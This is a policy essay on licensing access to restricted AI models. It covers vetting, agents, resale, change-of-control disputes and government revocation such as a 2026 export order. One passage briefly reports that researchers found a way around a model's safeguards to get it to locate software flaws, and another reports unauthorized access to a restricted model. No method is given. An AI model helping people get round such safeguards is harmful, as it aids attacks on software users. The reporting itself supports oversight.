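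Applicants who are honest when vetted can also become dishonest later. Suppose the hospital engineer gets into debt, finds a serious flaw in software that hundreds of hospitals use, and sells it to a criminal instead of reporting it. Her requests to the model would look like her normal work, because finding such flaws is her job. The developer's records would show what she asked but not what she did with the answer. The hospital group could make this harder by having a colleague see her findings too. OpenAI advises companies to name the person who runs the first task and the person who reviews it.

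She could also share her account. OpenAI makes this less convenient for individuals by requiring a physical key whose login credential can't be copied. A friend can't log in with just her password, and if she lends him the key, she needs a registered spare to log in herself. Or she could stay logged in and type his requests for him. OpenAI bans this, but it would see only requests from an approved user.

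The clearest reported failure of restricted access involved Anthropic's Mythos Preview. A few people in a private online chat group reportedly gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays Bloomberg's account that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed where the model was, using leaked information about the company's past practices. They reportedly kept using it but didn't carry out cyberattacks. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

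On that account, the weak point was one of Anthropic's own suppliers, so no Glasswing partner had to sell or lend its access. Stricter vetting of the partners would not have fixed that weakness. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes, considered a leak almost inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Anthropic's later limits reduce that number, but if 200 organisations each filled a limit of 25 users, 5,000 people would still have the most permissive access.

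Vetting can go wrong on the developer's side too. OpenAI found a technical fault in its checks on individuals, removed Daybreak Blue from the affected accounts and told their owners to apply again. Some of those owners were presumably honest researchers, but a developer that couldn't withdraw approvals would have had no way to correct the mistake.

The evidence that vetting reduces misuse is thin. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* claims that asking applicants for identification and details of their work, combined with the company's other safeguards, will "meaningfully reduce the risk of harm", though it doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse. Neither this document nor Anthropic's explanations of its own scheme include supporting figures. Useful figures would include how many applicants each company rejected and how many approved users it later caught misusing a model.

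Even those figures would be hard to interpret. Vetted users face fewer safeguards than the public, so the two groups can't do the same things, and the companies can count only the misuse they detect. The accounts affected by OpenAI's technical fault may offer a better comparison. If the fault let people through without a proper check, OpenAI could compare their requests with those of properly checked users of the same models. A large difference would suggest that the check had some effect. OpenAI hasn't explained what the fault was, so this comparison may not be possible.

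So far, the case for vetting is based on reasoning rather than measurement. Making attackers identify themselves probably deters some of them, but the companies' published claims don't show whether it stops most of them or only the least determined.

The value of vetting also depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards against misuse. Once attackers can download such a model, restricting who may use Mythos no longer denies them the capability, but honest users still have to go through the checks. Glasswing makes most sense as a head start for defenders to repair their software, so the case for such strict vetting of any particular model should weaken with time.

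### One holder and many agents

Unlike a driver, an approved AI user can do many jobs at once by starting agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI allows "approved users or services" to use a Daybreak project's credentials, so the immediate user may be a program running unattended. OpenAI also recommends a tool for companies that want to automate security work on a large scale. Anthropic's limits of 75 and 25 are on the number of people, not agents.

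Suppose the hospital engineer does ten tasks a day, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of straying into a system she has no permission to test. She will make that mistake about once every 1,000 working days, or roughly four years. If she runs 1,000 agents that each do ten tasks a day with the same error rate, it will happen about once a day, even though she is as honest and skilled as when the developer vetted her. Agents also multiply what a dishonest user can do, so one attacker who slips through vetting may do as much as a thousand could have done by hand.

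Cost restrains this a little. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 per million tokens (fragments of text) read and $40 per million written. At those prices, an agent that reads five million tokens and writes half a million in a day costs $60, so 1,000 of them cost $60,000 a day. The hospital group would notice that bill quickly. A bank might consider it worth paying, and a thief using the bank's credentials wouldn't pay it. Anthropic's subscriptions for individuals also have usage limits, though subscribers can buy extra use.

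A limit on who may operate a model therefore has to come with a limit on what the operator does with it. Capping the number of agents is probably the wrong way to do this, because one agent can work ten times as long as another or start other agents. A cap on computing power would be harder to evade, but it would restrict careful work as much as reckless work.

Limiting the systems the agents can reach would address the danger more directly. If 1,000 agents could reach only the hospital group's own network, a mistake could still hurt the group and its patients, but not a stranger's business. OpenAI already restricts the internet addresses from which customers may send requests to GPT-6 Cyber, which makes stolen credentials harder to use but doesn't limit what the agents attack. If the agents ran on the developer's computers, the developer could enforce a list of permitted targets. If the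 customer's software carries out the agents' commands, the customer would have to enforce the list, because the developer sees the commands but doesn't control the connection.

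## What is lost if licences cannot be bought and sold?

A ban on selling licences can leave a licence with a company that hardly uses it while another that would do far more with it goes without. An issuer that has checked that two applicants are safe still doesn't know which would get more out of the model, and both will claim to need it badly. If they can trade the licence, each has to back up that claim with money.

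### Coase on radio frequencies

The best-known version of this argument is about radio. In the 1950s the Federal Communications Commission gave away broadcasting licences, choosing among rival applicants after long hearings. In *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959), the economist Ronald Coase rejected the usual defence that the government had to decide who used frequencies because they were scarce. He replied that land and labour are scarce too, and that prices allocate both without a federal commission. In a passage reprinted in the Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023), he lists the police, taxi firms, oil explorers and film companies among the possible users of a frequency. He thought this variety made prices especially useful, presumably because officials would struggle to compare a taxi firm's needs with a film company's.

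Coase wanted the government to define what each right to use a radio frequency allowed, and then let holders trade those rights. Resale matters because an auction identifies the highest bidder only on the day it takes place. If a taxi firm wins a frequency and later loses its customers, it can sell the frequency to an oil company without the government having to notice that circumstances have changed.

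Two companies can run the same AI model without interfering with each other, unlike two broadcasters on the same frequency. If the issuer can approve both, a ban on selling licences wastes very little. Coase's argument therefore applies mainly where something limits the number of licences, such as a shortage of computing power, a cap on copies of the weights, or an issuer that approves only a short list of partners.

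Even then, the highest bidder may not be the one who does the most good. A volunteer who maintains a free software library used by thousands of hospitals might prevent enormous damage with a bug-finding model but earn nothing from it, so a bank could easily outbid her. An issuer that wants such people to have access would have to reserve licences for them or pay for their use, as Anthropic did with its credits for Glasswing.

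### Investment, black markets and incumbents

A holder who can't sell her licence also has less reason to invest in using it. Suppose a security company could spend $1 million on tools built around a model, and the tools would earn $200,000 a year for ten years. The owner plans to retire after four years. If the licence ends when she retires, the tools will earn only $800,000, so she won't build them. If she could sell the business with its licence for $600,000, she would end up $400,000 ahead.

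But she could make the sale conditional on the issuer approving the buyer, as the medical software firm could with its add-on, so she doesn't need an unrestricted right to sell. Her incentive would then depend on how predictable the issuer was. If she thought a buyer had only a 50 per cent chance of approval, she could expect $300,000 instead of $600,000, and her expected profit would fall to $100,000.

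Bans on sale also create black markets. Soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which it did not offer in China, sellers on Chinese shopping sites advertised ready-made accounts. If a restricted licence were sold illegally, the issuer's records would still name the seller as its holder. Honest buyers would use a legal route if there were one, so the issuer would know who they were and could treat any remaining secret sale as more suspicious. Criminals would fail the vetting and keep buying illegally. The threat of a black market is therefore a good argument for approving honest buyers quickly, but a poor one for letting anybody buy.

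Finally, a ban can protect established companies. If an issuer has granted all the licences it intends to, a newcomer can enter only by taking over an existing one, which the ban prevents. But allowing sales may not help the newcomer either. Suppose a company would earn $10 million a year as the only licensed supplier of a service, but it and a competitor would earn $3 million each. If a second licence comes up for sale, the newcomer will pay at most $3 million a year for it, while the established company will pay up to $7 million a year to keep it unused. The established company will outbid the newcomer, and customers will have one supplier instead of two. An issuer that caps the number of licences and allows sales therefore also needs to limit how many one company can own.

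### When Epstein would restrict sales

Richard Epstein's *Why Restrain Alienation?* (1985) starts from the presumption that owners may sell what they own. A sale benefits both parties and usually doesn't affect anyone else. The buyer of a car, for example, has the same duty not to run people over as the seller had. Anyone who wants to forbid a sale should therefore have to show that it harms outsiders. Epstein accepts two main kinds of harm as grounds for forbidding one.

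One reason to restrict a sale is that the buyer may use what he buys to harm strangers, and the law can't be relied on to catch him in time. This reason applies to guns and to AI models that can break into hospital networks.

A sale may also drain a resource that several people share. A farmer who is allowed to take river water only for her own fields will take a limited amount. If she could sell it to a distant city, she would take as much as she could, and her neighbours downstream would run short.

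Flat-rate AI subscriptions can depend on customers leaving part of their allowance unused. Suppose a provider charges $200 a month for a plan that would cost it $1,000 to serve if the customer used the full allowance. The average customer uses 15 per cent, which costs the provider $150, so the plan is profitable. If customers could sell what they didn't use, the provider would have to raise the price or lower the allowance, and most customers would be worse off. This is a reasonable ground for banning resale, though it is unrelated to safety.

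Some libertarians reject even the limited restrictions that Epstein accepts. Block (2006), in *Epstein on alienation*, calls them unfounded and argues that Epstein undermines his own case by not banning other things. Epstein may be inconsistent, but that could equally be a reason for more restrictions. Block's position would be more attractive if courts could reliably make attackers pay for the damage afterwards.

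Coase also saw that trade has limits when many people are affected. A factory can bargain with one neighbour about its smoke but hardly with a whole city, and he thought the case for general regulation was stronger there. Similarly, the patients of every hospital that a model might help to attack can't pay a licence holder not to sell the licence to a criminal.

### A sale worth $3 million a year

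Suppose a laboratory gains $2 million a year from its licence to run a bug-finding model, a security company would gain $5 million a year from the same licence, and the issuer won't grant a second one. Any price between $2 million and $5 million a year would leave both better off, so a ban on sale costs the two of them $3 million a year in total.

Suppose nobody checks the buyer, and there is a 1 per cent chance each year that it will misuse the model or let a thief do so. If that would cost other people $400 million, the expected harm is $4 million a year, and the sale makes society $1 million a year worse off. If vetting cuts the chance to 0.1 per cent, the expected harm falls to $400,000 a year, and the sale is worth $2.6 million a year before the cost of the vetting. The last two rows of the table change the size of the possible harm.

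| Arrangement | Gain to buyer and seller | Expected harm to others | Net result per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sale | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Sale without vetting | $3 million | $4 million | –$1 million |
| Sale after vetting | $3 million | $0.4 million | +$2.6 million |
| Sale without vetting, possible harm of $200 million | $3 million | $2 million | +$1 million |
| Sale after vetting, possible harm of $4 billion | $3 million | $4 million | –$1 million |

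The result depends mostly on the chance of misuse and the damage it would do, which are the two numbers people know least about. If the possible harm is $400 million, an unchecked sale is worth allowing only if the chance of misuse is below 0.75 per cent a year. Nobody can tell a 0.5 per cent chance from a 1 per cent chance for a kind of misuse that has rarely happened. The buyer's gain of $5 million is much easier to estimate, so an official who relied only on well-measured numbers would approve too many sales.

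The assumed effect of vetting matters just as much. If vetting cut the risk only from 1 per cent to 0.7 per cent, the sale would be worth $200,000 a year, and the vetting might cost more than that.

If vetting cost $300,000 and took six months, during which the laboratory kept the licence, the sale would bring a net gain of $1 million in the first year and $2.6 million in each later year. Vetting would therefore be well worth it for a permanent transfer, but pointless for a laboratory that wanted to lend its licence for a month.

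The table also assumes that the laboratory poses no risk. If it has the same 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm as a vetted buyer, selling to that buyer adds no danger, and the whole $3 million is a gain. In the last row, where $4 billion is at stake, the laboratory's own use would then cause $4 million of expected harm a year for a benefit of $2 million, so it should not have a licence. The security company's use would be worth more than the harm. A large potential harm may therefore be a reason not to issue the licence in the first place, rather than a reason to ban its sale.

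But the case for selling depends most on the assumption that the issuer won't grant another licence. If the issuer could vet the security company and approve it directly, the laboratory would keep its $2 million, and the new licence would add $5 million in benefits and $400,000 in expected harm. The net gain would be $4.6 million, compared with $2.6 million from the sale. So where the number of licences doesn't need to be capped, accepting new applications is better than allowing sales.

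### What the issuer's consent should involve

Where there is a cap, allowing transfers with the issuer's consent seems the best compromise. It keeps most of the gain from trade and stops a buyer from avoiding the vetting. It also lets the issuer charge for its consent. In the example, an issuer that could refuse for any reason might demand $2.5 million a year, and the buyer and seller would still be slightly better off than without the sale.

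English law has dealt with the same problem in leases. When a lease requires the landlord's consent for a transfer, a 1927 statute generally bars the landlord from refusing unreasonably. A 1988 statute requires him to decide within a reasonable time and to give written reasons if he refuses. He can object that the new tenant is unlikely to pay the rent, but he can't use his consent to get better terms than the lease gave him.

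An AI licence could have similar terms. The issuer would apply the same tests to a buyer as to a new applicant, charge only what the checks cost, and answer by a fixed date. The seller would remain responsible for the licence until the issuer recorded the transfer. If the issuer missed the deadline, the seller could complain to a court or an appeals body and keep using the model in the meantime. Treating the issuer's silence as approval, as some planning systems do, would be reckless for a dangerous model.

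### When the licensed company is itself sold

A ban on selling access, like OpenAI's for Daybreak, may not cover the sale of the customer itself. A company is legally separate from its shareholders, so it keeps its contracts and licence when they change. Someone who would fail the vetting can therefore buy a company that has passed it, replace the managers, and run the model.

Under American law, a party to an ordinary contract can usually assign its rights to someone else unless the contract forbids it. But someone with a non-exclusive patent or copyright licence, meaning that the owner may license others too, generally can't assign it without the owner's consent, even if the licence doesn't mention assignment. In a 1996 case about the bankrupt computer maker Everex, a federal appeals court explained that if licensees could assign freely, each would become a potential competitor to the patent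 owner in the market for licences.

Courts disagree about what counts as an assignment when companies combine. In *Cincom Systems v. Novelis* (2009), the court found a forbidden transfer when a manufacturer merged a licensed subsidiary into a sister company during an internal reorganisation, even though the software stayed on the same computer. In *Meso Scale v. Roche* (2013), a Delaware court found no assignment in a takeover where the licensed company survived as a subsidiary of the buyer. A federal court in California had decided the opposite in a similar case in 1991. A simple purchase of shares is usually not an assignment.

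It is also unclear whether these rules apply to AI models, because hosted access is largely a service contract and the copyright status of weights is unsettled. An issuer that cares who owns its customers has to include terms on changes of ownership in the contract.

A change-of-control clause defines an event, typically someone acquiring more than half of the votes or the power to appoint most of the board, and attaches a consequence to it. The licence may end automatically, the company may need consent beforehand, or the issuer may have a limited time to cancel. Such clauses can apply only to certain buyers. In *PPG v. Guardian* (1979), a dispute about patents for bending glass, one licence ended if a carmaker or another glass manufacturer gained control of the licensed company, but not if a bank did.

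Another method is to make ownership a permanent condition. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places it doesn't serve, such as China. This covers customers that were foreign-owned from the start as well as those bought later. But someone who wants influence can stay under the threshold by buying 49 per cent, or by signing a partnership agreement instead of buying shares.

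### OpenAI and Cursor

The most prominent test of such a clause so far involved Cursor, an AI coding program that offered models from several developers. In April 2026 its maker, Anysphere, formed a partnership with SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI two months earlier. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout* reports that SpaceX got an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay a $10 billion break-up fee. SpaceX exercised the option in June and completed the purchase on 14 August.

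Two weeks later, on 28 August, OpenAI announced that it intended to end its contract to supply models to Cursor. It proposed a cut-off date of 12 November, which it described as the maximum notice the contract allowed, and said it would not supply any new models in the meantime. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that the contract gave it a "limited time window" to cancel after a change of control.

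OpenAI's stated reason was distrust of the new owner. It said that Twitter broke a contract with it after Musk bought the company, and that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Twitter and xAI are now both part of SpaceX. OpenAI also said it had a new level of accountability for how customers used Astra, its forthcoming model.

Musk replied that he "couldn't care less" and called OpenAI's leaders untrustworthy. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, was more conciliatory. He said that OpenAI accounted for about 5 per cent of Cursor's traffic and that the two companies were discussing a solution. Anthropic, whose models accounted for much more of Cursor's use, promised to provide more computing power for them.

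The cut-off would not have stopped people from using OpenAI's models in Cursor. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), a user could enter credentials from her own OpenAI account and pay OpenAI directly, though several features, including autocomplete, would not work that way. She could also install Codex, OpenAI's rival coding tool, inside Cursor.

On 12 November, the cutoff date, OpenAI extended the access without setting a new one. At the end of the month SpaceX renamed the program Grok Build, after its own models. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement to keep OpenAI's models on the platform and add the GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI credited "important technical progress" by the two teams and said the agreement strengthened protections around the use of its models and their outputs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff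 and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). Grok Build said it was committed to offering a variety of outside models.

Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* adds that OpenAI did not explain why it changed its mind, and that the details of the protections are unknown. It also reports TechCrunch's unconfirmed guesses that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public and that SpaceX hoped to sell OpenAI computing power.

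### Anthropic and Windsurf

Anthropic had acted more abruptly a year earlier. In June 2025 it cut most of Windsurf's access to its Claude models after reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, another coding tool, for about $3 billion. DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf’s access to Claude* reports that Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained of "less than five days of notice". Users could still connect their own Anthropic accounts.

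Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan explained why the company had cut Windsurf's access to Claude: "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that he also mentioned a shortage of computing power and a preference for lasting partnerships. The shortage was probably real, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic denied access to Windsurf in particular. When Anthropic released Claude 4 that spring, Cursor and other coding tools seem to have had direct access from the first day, while Windsurf did not, according to The American Bazaar (2025).

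Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* (2025) pointed out that Windsurf was still an independent company as far as the public knew. OpenAI's purchase then fell through. In July Google hired Mohan and some of his colleagues, and Cognition, a maker of coding agents, bought the rest of the business. Windsurf had lost its access because of a sale to OpenAI that never happened. A proper change-of-control clause would have protected it. OpenAI, for example, could cancel Cursor's contract on this ground only after SpaceX had completed its purchase of Cursor.

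### Safety, competition or the issuer's own position?

OpenAI's safety argument in the Cursor case deserves some weight. OpenAI cited the past conduct of the new owner's companies, which is the sort of evidence an issuer would consider when vetting any applicant. It withheld new models immediately, when the strongest was about to be released. Because its right to cancel would expire, it could not wait a year to see how SpaceX behaved. Letting users connect their own accounts was consistent with this argument, since OpenAI could monitor and close each account.

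Other facts suggest a commercial motive. OpenAI let a company it distrusted keep access to its existing models for 76 days and then extended the period, which it is unlikely to have done if it had feared an attack on a hospital. The protections it obtained in December cover its models' outputs, which its terms forbid customers to use to develop competing models. OpenAI was therefore probably worried in part that SpaceX would use those outputs to train Grok. That could affect safety, because a model trained to imitate OpenAI's might lack the original's safeguards, but it would most obviously harm OpenAI.

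The clause was also triggered rather late for either purpose. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX said in June, two months before the purchase closed, that it had been training a model jointly with Cursor for several months. If the danger was that a rival would learn from OpenAI's outputs, that danger began with the partnership. An issuer worried about this needs a clause that covers joint development as well as ownership.

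Neither case shows a clause protecting competition. The market-research firm IDC argued in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the withdrawal made access to models a competitive tool and strengthened Codex. A small company that depends on one developer's model may also find it hard to sell itself to that developer's rivals. Cursor could absorb the loss of 5 per cent of its traffic, but a company that relied on OpenAI for 60 per cent of its traffic would be worth much less to SpaceX than to a buyer OpenAI liked, so OpenAI would in effect have a say in who bought it.

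Still, the Cursor dispute ended much as Coase might have predicted. Both companies stood to gain from continued access, and they agreed on terms 110 days after the takeover. The clause gave OpenAI the leverage to obtain protections that the old contract presumably lacked. But the companies negotiated only in their own interests. If Astra is dangerous in the wrong hands, outsiders also have an interest in whether those protections work, but they can't read the terms.

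A private developer is entitled to refuse to supply a competitor. But when the same clause covers both competitors and dangerous owners, outsiders cannot tell which reason the developer is using. Two clauses would be clearer. One would let the issuer suspend access at once if a new owner failed the vetting required of any applicant. The other would let a developer stop supplying a rival for commercial reasons, but only after a completed takeover and with several months' notice, so that customers who had done nothing wrong could move their work elsewhere. A public issuer, which has no rivals, would need only the first.

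## Who should be able to revoke a licence, and by what procedure?

In June 2026 the US government cut off all users of two Anthropic models within hours, by letter. Nobody had agreed beforehand who could do that, what evidence they would need, or how anyone could challenge the decision. By contrast, OpenAI's dispute with SpaceX concerned one contract, and Cursor's users never lost access to OpenAI's models.

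### The June 2026 export order

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to its Glasswing partners.

At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality at such short notice, so it switched both models off for all customers.

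On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos but left the requirement for Fable in place (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). So the version with fewer safeguards came back first, probably because the government could list the organisations that had it, while nobody had a similar list of Fable's users.

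The Commerce Department withdrew the requirement on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and Fable returned the next day after being unavailable for about 18 days. S&P Global (2026) calls this only a partial reversal, and Anthropic was still consulting officials about which other partners could have Mythos.

The department created a licence requirement that took effect before Anthropic had time to apply for a licence. This wasn't technically a revocation, because nobody had needed a licence until then, but it had the same effect on a customer who had been using Fable that afternoon.

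### Two accounts of the flaw

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that got the model to identify flaws in software. According to David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. In his account, relayed by Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the order was a reluctant last resort against a company that put its consumer product before safety.

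Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. Members asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had warned the White House. Kessler would not confirm them and said the decision came from the government's "evaluation of the risks", not from a phone call. He also said he had not needed the sign-off from other departments that an ordinary export licence requires. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote after the controls ended that officials had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

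Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account. Anthropic complains that the government gave it only verbal evidence and no details of the concern. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor, known flaws. The company later reported that several weaker models, some from other companies, could find the same ones. Even so, it trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though the filter also blocks more harmless requests from people writing or correcting code.

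Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic or Sacks was right, because Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result of the tests it published, and the government published nothing. If Anthropic was right, its customers lost Fable for 18 days and then got back a slightly more annoying version, for hardly any gain in safety. If Sacks was right, the order forced the company to make a repair it had refused to make. A short written finding from CAISI, the government's testing centre, would have made the dispute much easier to judge.

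### Was it an export?

Lutnick's letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach certain foreign military-intelligence services. The department has fairly often sent such "is-informed" letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. These letters are private and take effect without public consultation.

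The main doubt is whether using a hosted model counts as an export. A Fable customer receives only text, not the weights. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department took the view, in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law didn't cover it.

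The government could reply that a foreign company might ask a model enough questions to train its own model on the answers, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply weak. A skilled programmer can, with effort, reconstruct the original code of a compiled program, yet the export rules don't treat giving the compiled version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

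The order was also much broader than the military-intelligence regulation it cited, which concerns listed countries such as Russia and China. The letter applied equally to Canadian and Russian programmers. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the authority was at least plausible. He suggested that some of a model's answers might be controlled technology if they contained information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. But Lutnick restricted the models without identifying any such answers, and this theory would better support a ban on certain answers than a ban on foreigners.

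Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the US government on 23 June. The American company makes software for litigators and employs programmers in Canada, who lost access to Fable along with everyone else. It claimed a "contractual right and license" to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), and argued that the department had exceeded its powers. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes its claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential".

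That is hard to accept in full, because Fable had been on sale for only three days when the letter arrived and Anthropic's older models kept working. But Legion's legal argument deserved a ruling, and it didn't get one because Legion dropped the suit once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). Spencer Fane, which represented Legion, says the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". An 18-day ban will often end before a judge can rule on it, so the government can impose another on the same disputed grounds.

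### The case for revocability

Anthropic objected to how the government acted, but said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set by statute. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power, with protection against political favouritism.

The strongest reason for a power to revoke licences is that tests before release don't find everything. Anthropic, outside testers and the American and British governments had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's researchers still found something within days. A model can also become more dangerous while its weights stay the same, for instance if someone connects it to better tools. Licence holders can change too. The hospital engineer may start selling the flaws she finds, or her employer may stop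 protecting its passwords. An issuer that can't revoke a licence has to judge all of this correctly when granting it.

Suppose a model would be worth $10 million a year to its users for ten years, with a 5 per cent chance of a hidden flaw that would cost other people $300 million a year. If nobody could revoke the licence, the expected harm would be $150 million against benefits of $100 million, and a careful issuer would refuse to grant it. If the issuer would find the flaw within a year and could then end the licence, the expected harm would fall to $15 million and the expected benefits only to $95.5 million. The holder is better off with a revocable licence, because she wouldn't get an irrevocable one. Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network said "Brakes are the reason cars go fast" to make the same point about a shutdown bill, in a press release from Congressman Ted Lieu's office.

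### The case against easy revocation

People build tools and services on models they expect to keep using. After the June order, lawyers writing in the National Law Review advised companies to look for every internal tool, sales platform and automated agent that might be sending requests to the banned models, and to check their promises to customers before switching models.

Suppose the hospital group could spend $1 million on software built around a model, which would save it $300,000 a year for five years. With secure access, it would come out $500,000 ahead. If it had a 20 per cent chance each year of permanently losing access before that year's savings arrived, it could expect to save about $807,000, so it wouldn't build the software. If the chance were 5 per cent, it could expect to save about $1.29 million, so it would build it. Unpredictable revocation therefore discourages investment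 even by holders whose licences would never have been revoked.

Revocation is also a convenient way to punish critics. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Days earlier, he had threatened to use a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. In August Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and had denied it due process before imposing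 these measures.

The courts disagree to some extent. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) explains that Anthropic had brought a narrower case in Washington about a different Pentagon rule. A divided appeals panel in that case let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain, and in October the company asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

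Neither case was about the June letter, and no court has found that it was a punishment. But Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities. When officials keep their reasons secret, outsiders can't tell whether they acted for a good reason or out of a grudge.

An official may be able to influence a company without revoking its licence. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the president's voluntary procedure for new models. A company that depends on an official's restraint will usually try to please him. Private issuers can put the same pressure on rivals, as OpenAI could on SpaceX once it had the right to cancel Cursor's contract.

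### What other licence holders are owed

In *The New Property* (1964), the American law professor Charles Reich described how people depended on governments for more and more of their wealth, in the form of licences, jobs, contracts and benefits granted on conditions. A doctor's licence could be worth more to her than her house, but officials could take the licence far more easily.

One of Reich's examples was Edward Barsky, a New York doctor who went to jail for refusing to give a congressional committee the records of an anti-fascist refugee organisation. New York then suspended his medical licence for six months, although nobody had questioned his skill as a doctor. The Supreme Court upheld the suspension in 1954.

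Reich wanted the conditions on a licence to be relevant to its purpose, and the holder to have a hearing and a decision that a court could review. He thought revocation should be a last resort. He suggested that the government should perhaps compensate a holder who had done nothing wrong if it needed to end her licence for reasons of public policy. Reich called a holder's rights in a licence "property" because he wanted them to be secure, not because he wanted people to sell them. In Hohfeld's terms, he wanted the holder to have an immunity against the issuer.

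In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that Georgia could not take away an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first giving him a hearing on whether there was a reasonable possibility that he would be found liable. Bell, a clergyman who drove between three rural communities, had no insurance when a five-year-old girl rode her bicycle into the side of his car. Her parents claimed $5,000, and Georgia told him to deposit that sum or lose his licence. Officials refused to consider whether the accident was his fault. The court reasoned that calling the licence a mere privilege made no difference, since people may need one to earn a living.

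The court made an exception for emergencies. In 1979 it let Massachusetts suspend the licence of a driver who had refused a breath test, without a hearing beforehand, because he could get one as soon as he surrendered the licence. It had also held, in *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), that the Constitution protects a benefit only if some other law gives the holder a legitimate claim to it. Holders of AI licences would therefore have very little claim to them if Congress let the issuer revoke them for any reason. If Congress listed the permitted reasons, such as misuse or a newly discovered danger, a holder could demand a hearing on whether any of them applied.

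Congress also protects licence holders generally through the Administrative Procedure Act. Under 5 U.S.C. 558(c), a federal agency that wants to withdraw, suspend or revoke a licence must first tell the holder in writing what facts or conduct might justify doing so, and give her a chance to show that she complies with the rules or to start complying. The agency can skip both steps if she broke the rules wilfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires it.

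For AI, the safety exception could easily become the normal procedure, because an issuer that revokes access to a dangerous model will nearly always cite safety. Congress has also exempted the department's export controls from section 558(c) and most of the rest of the Act, so Anthropic couldn't have relied on that section in June even if Lutnick had been revoking a licence. Whoever drafts an AI licensing statute would have to decide whether to repeat that exemption.

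### When the issuer is a company

Neither *Bell* nor section 558(c) binds a private developer, so a customer's protection depends mainly on her contract. Consumer terms usually let the provider suspend an account at once if it suspects a breach. Business contracts more often require notice, but the notice may be short. Windsurf got less than five days. Business contracts also commonly limit a customer's damages to roughly what she has paid in the past year. If the hospital group pays $60,000 a year and a mistaken suspension costs it $2 million, it may recover only $60,000.

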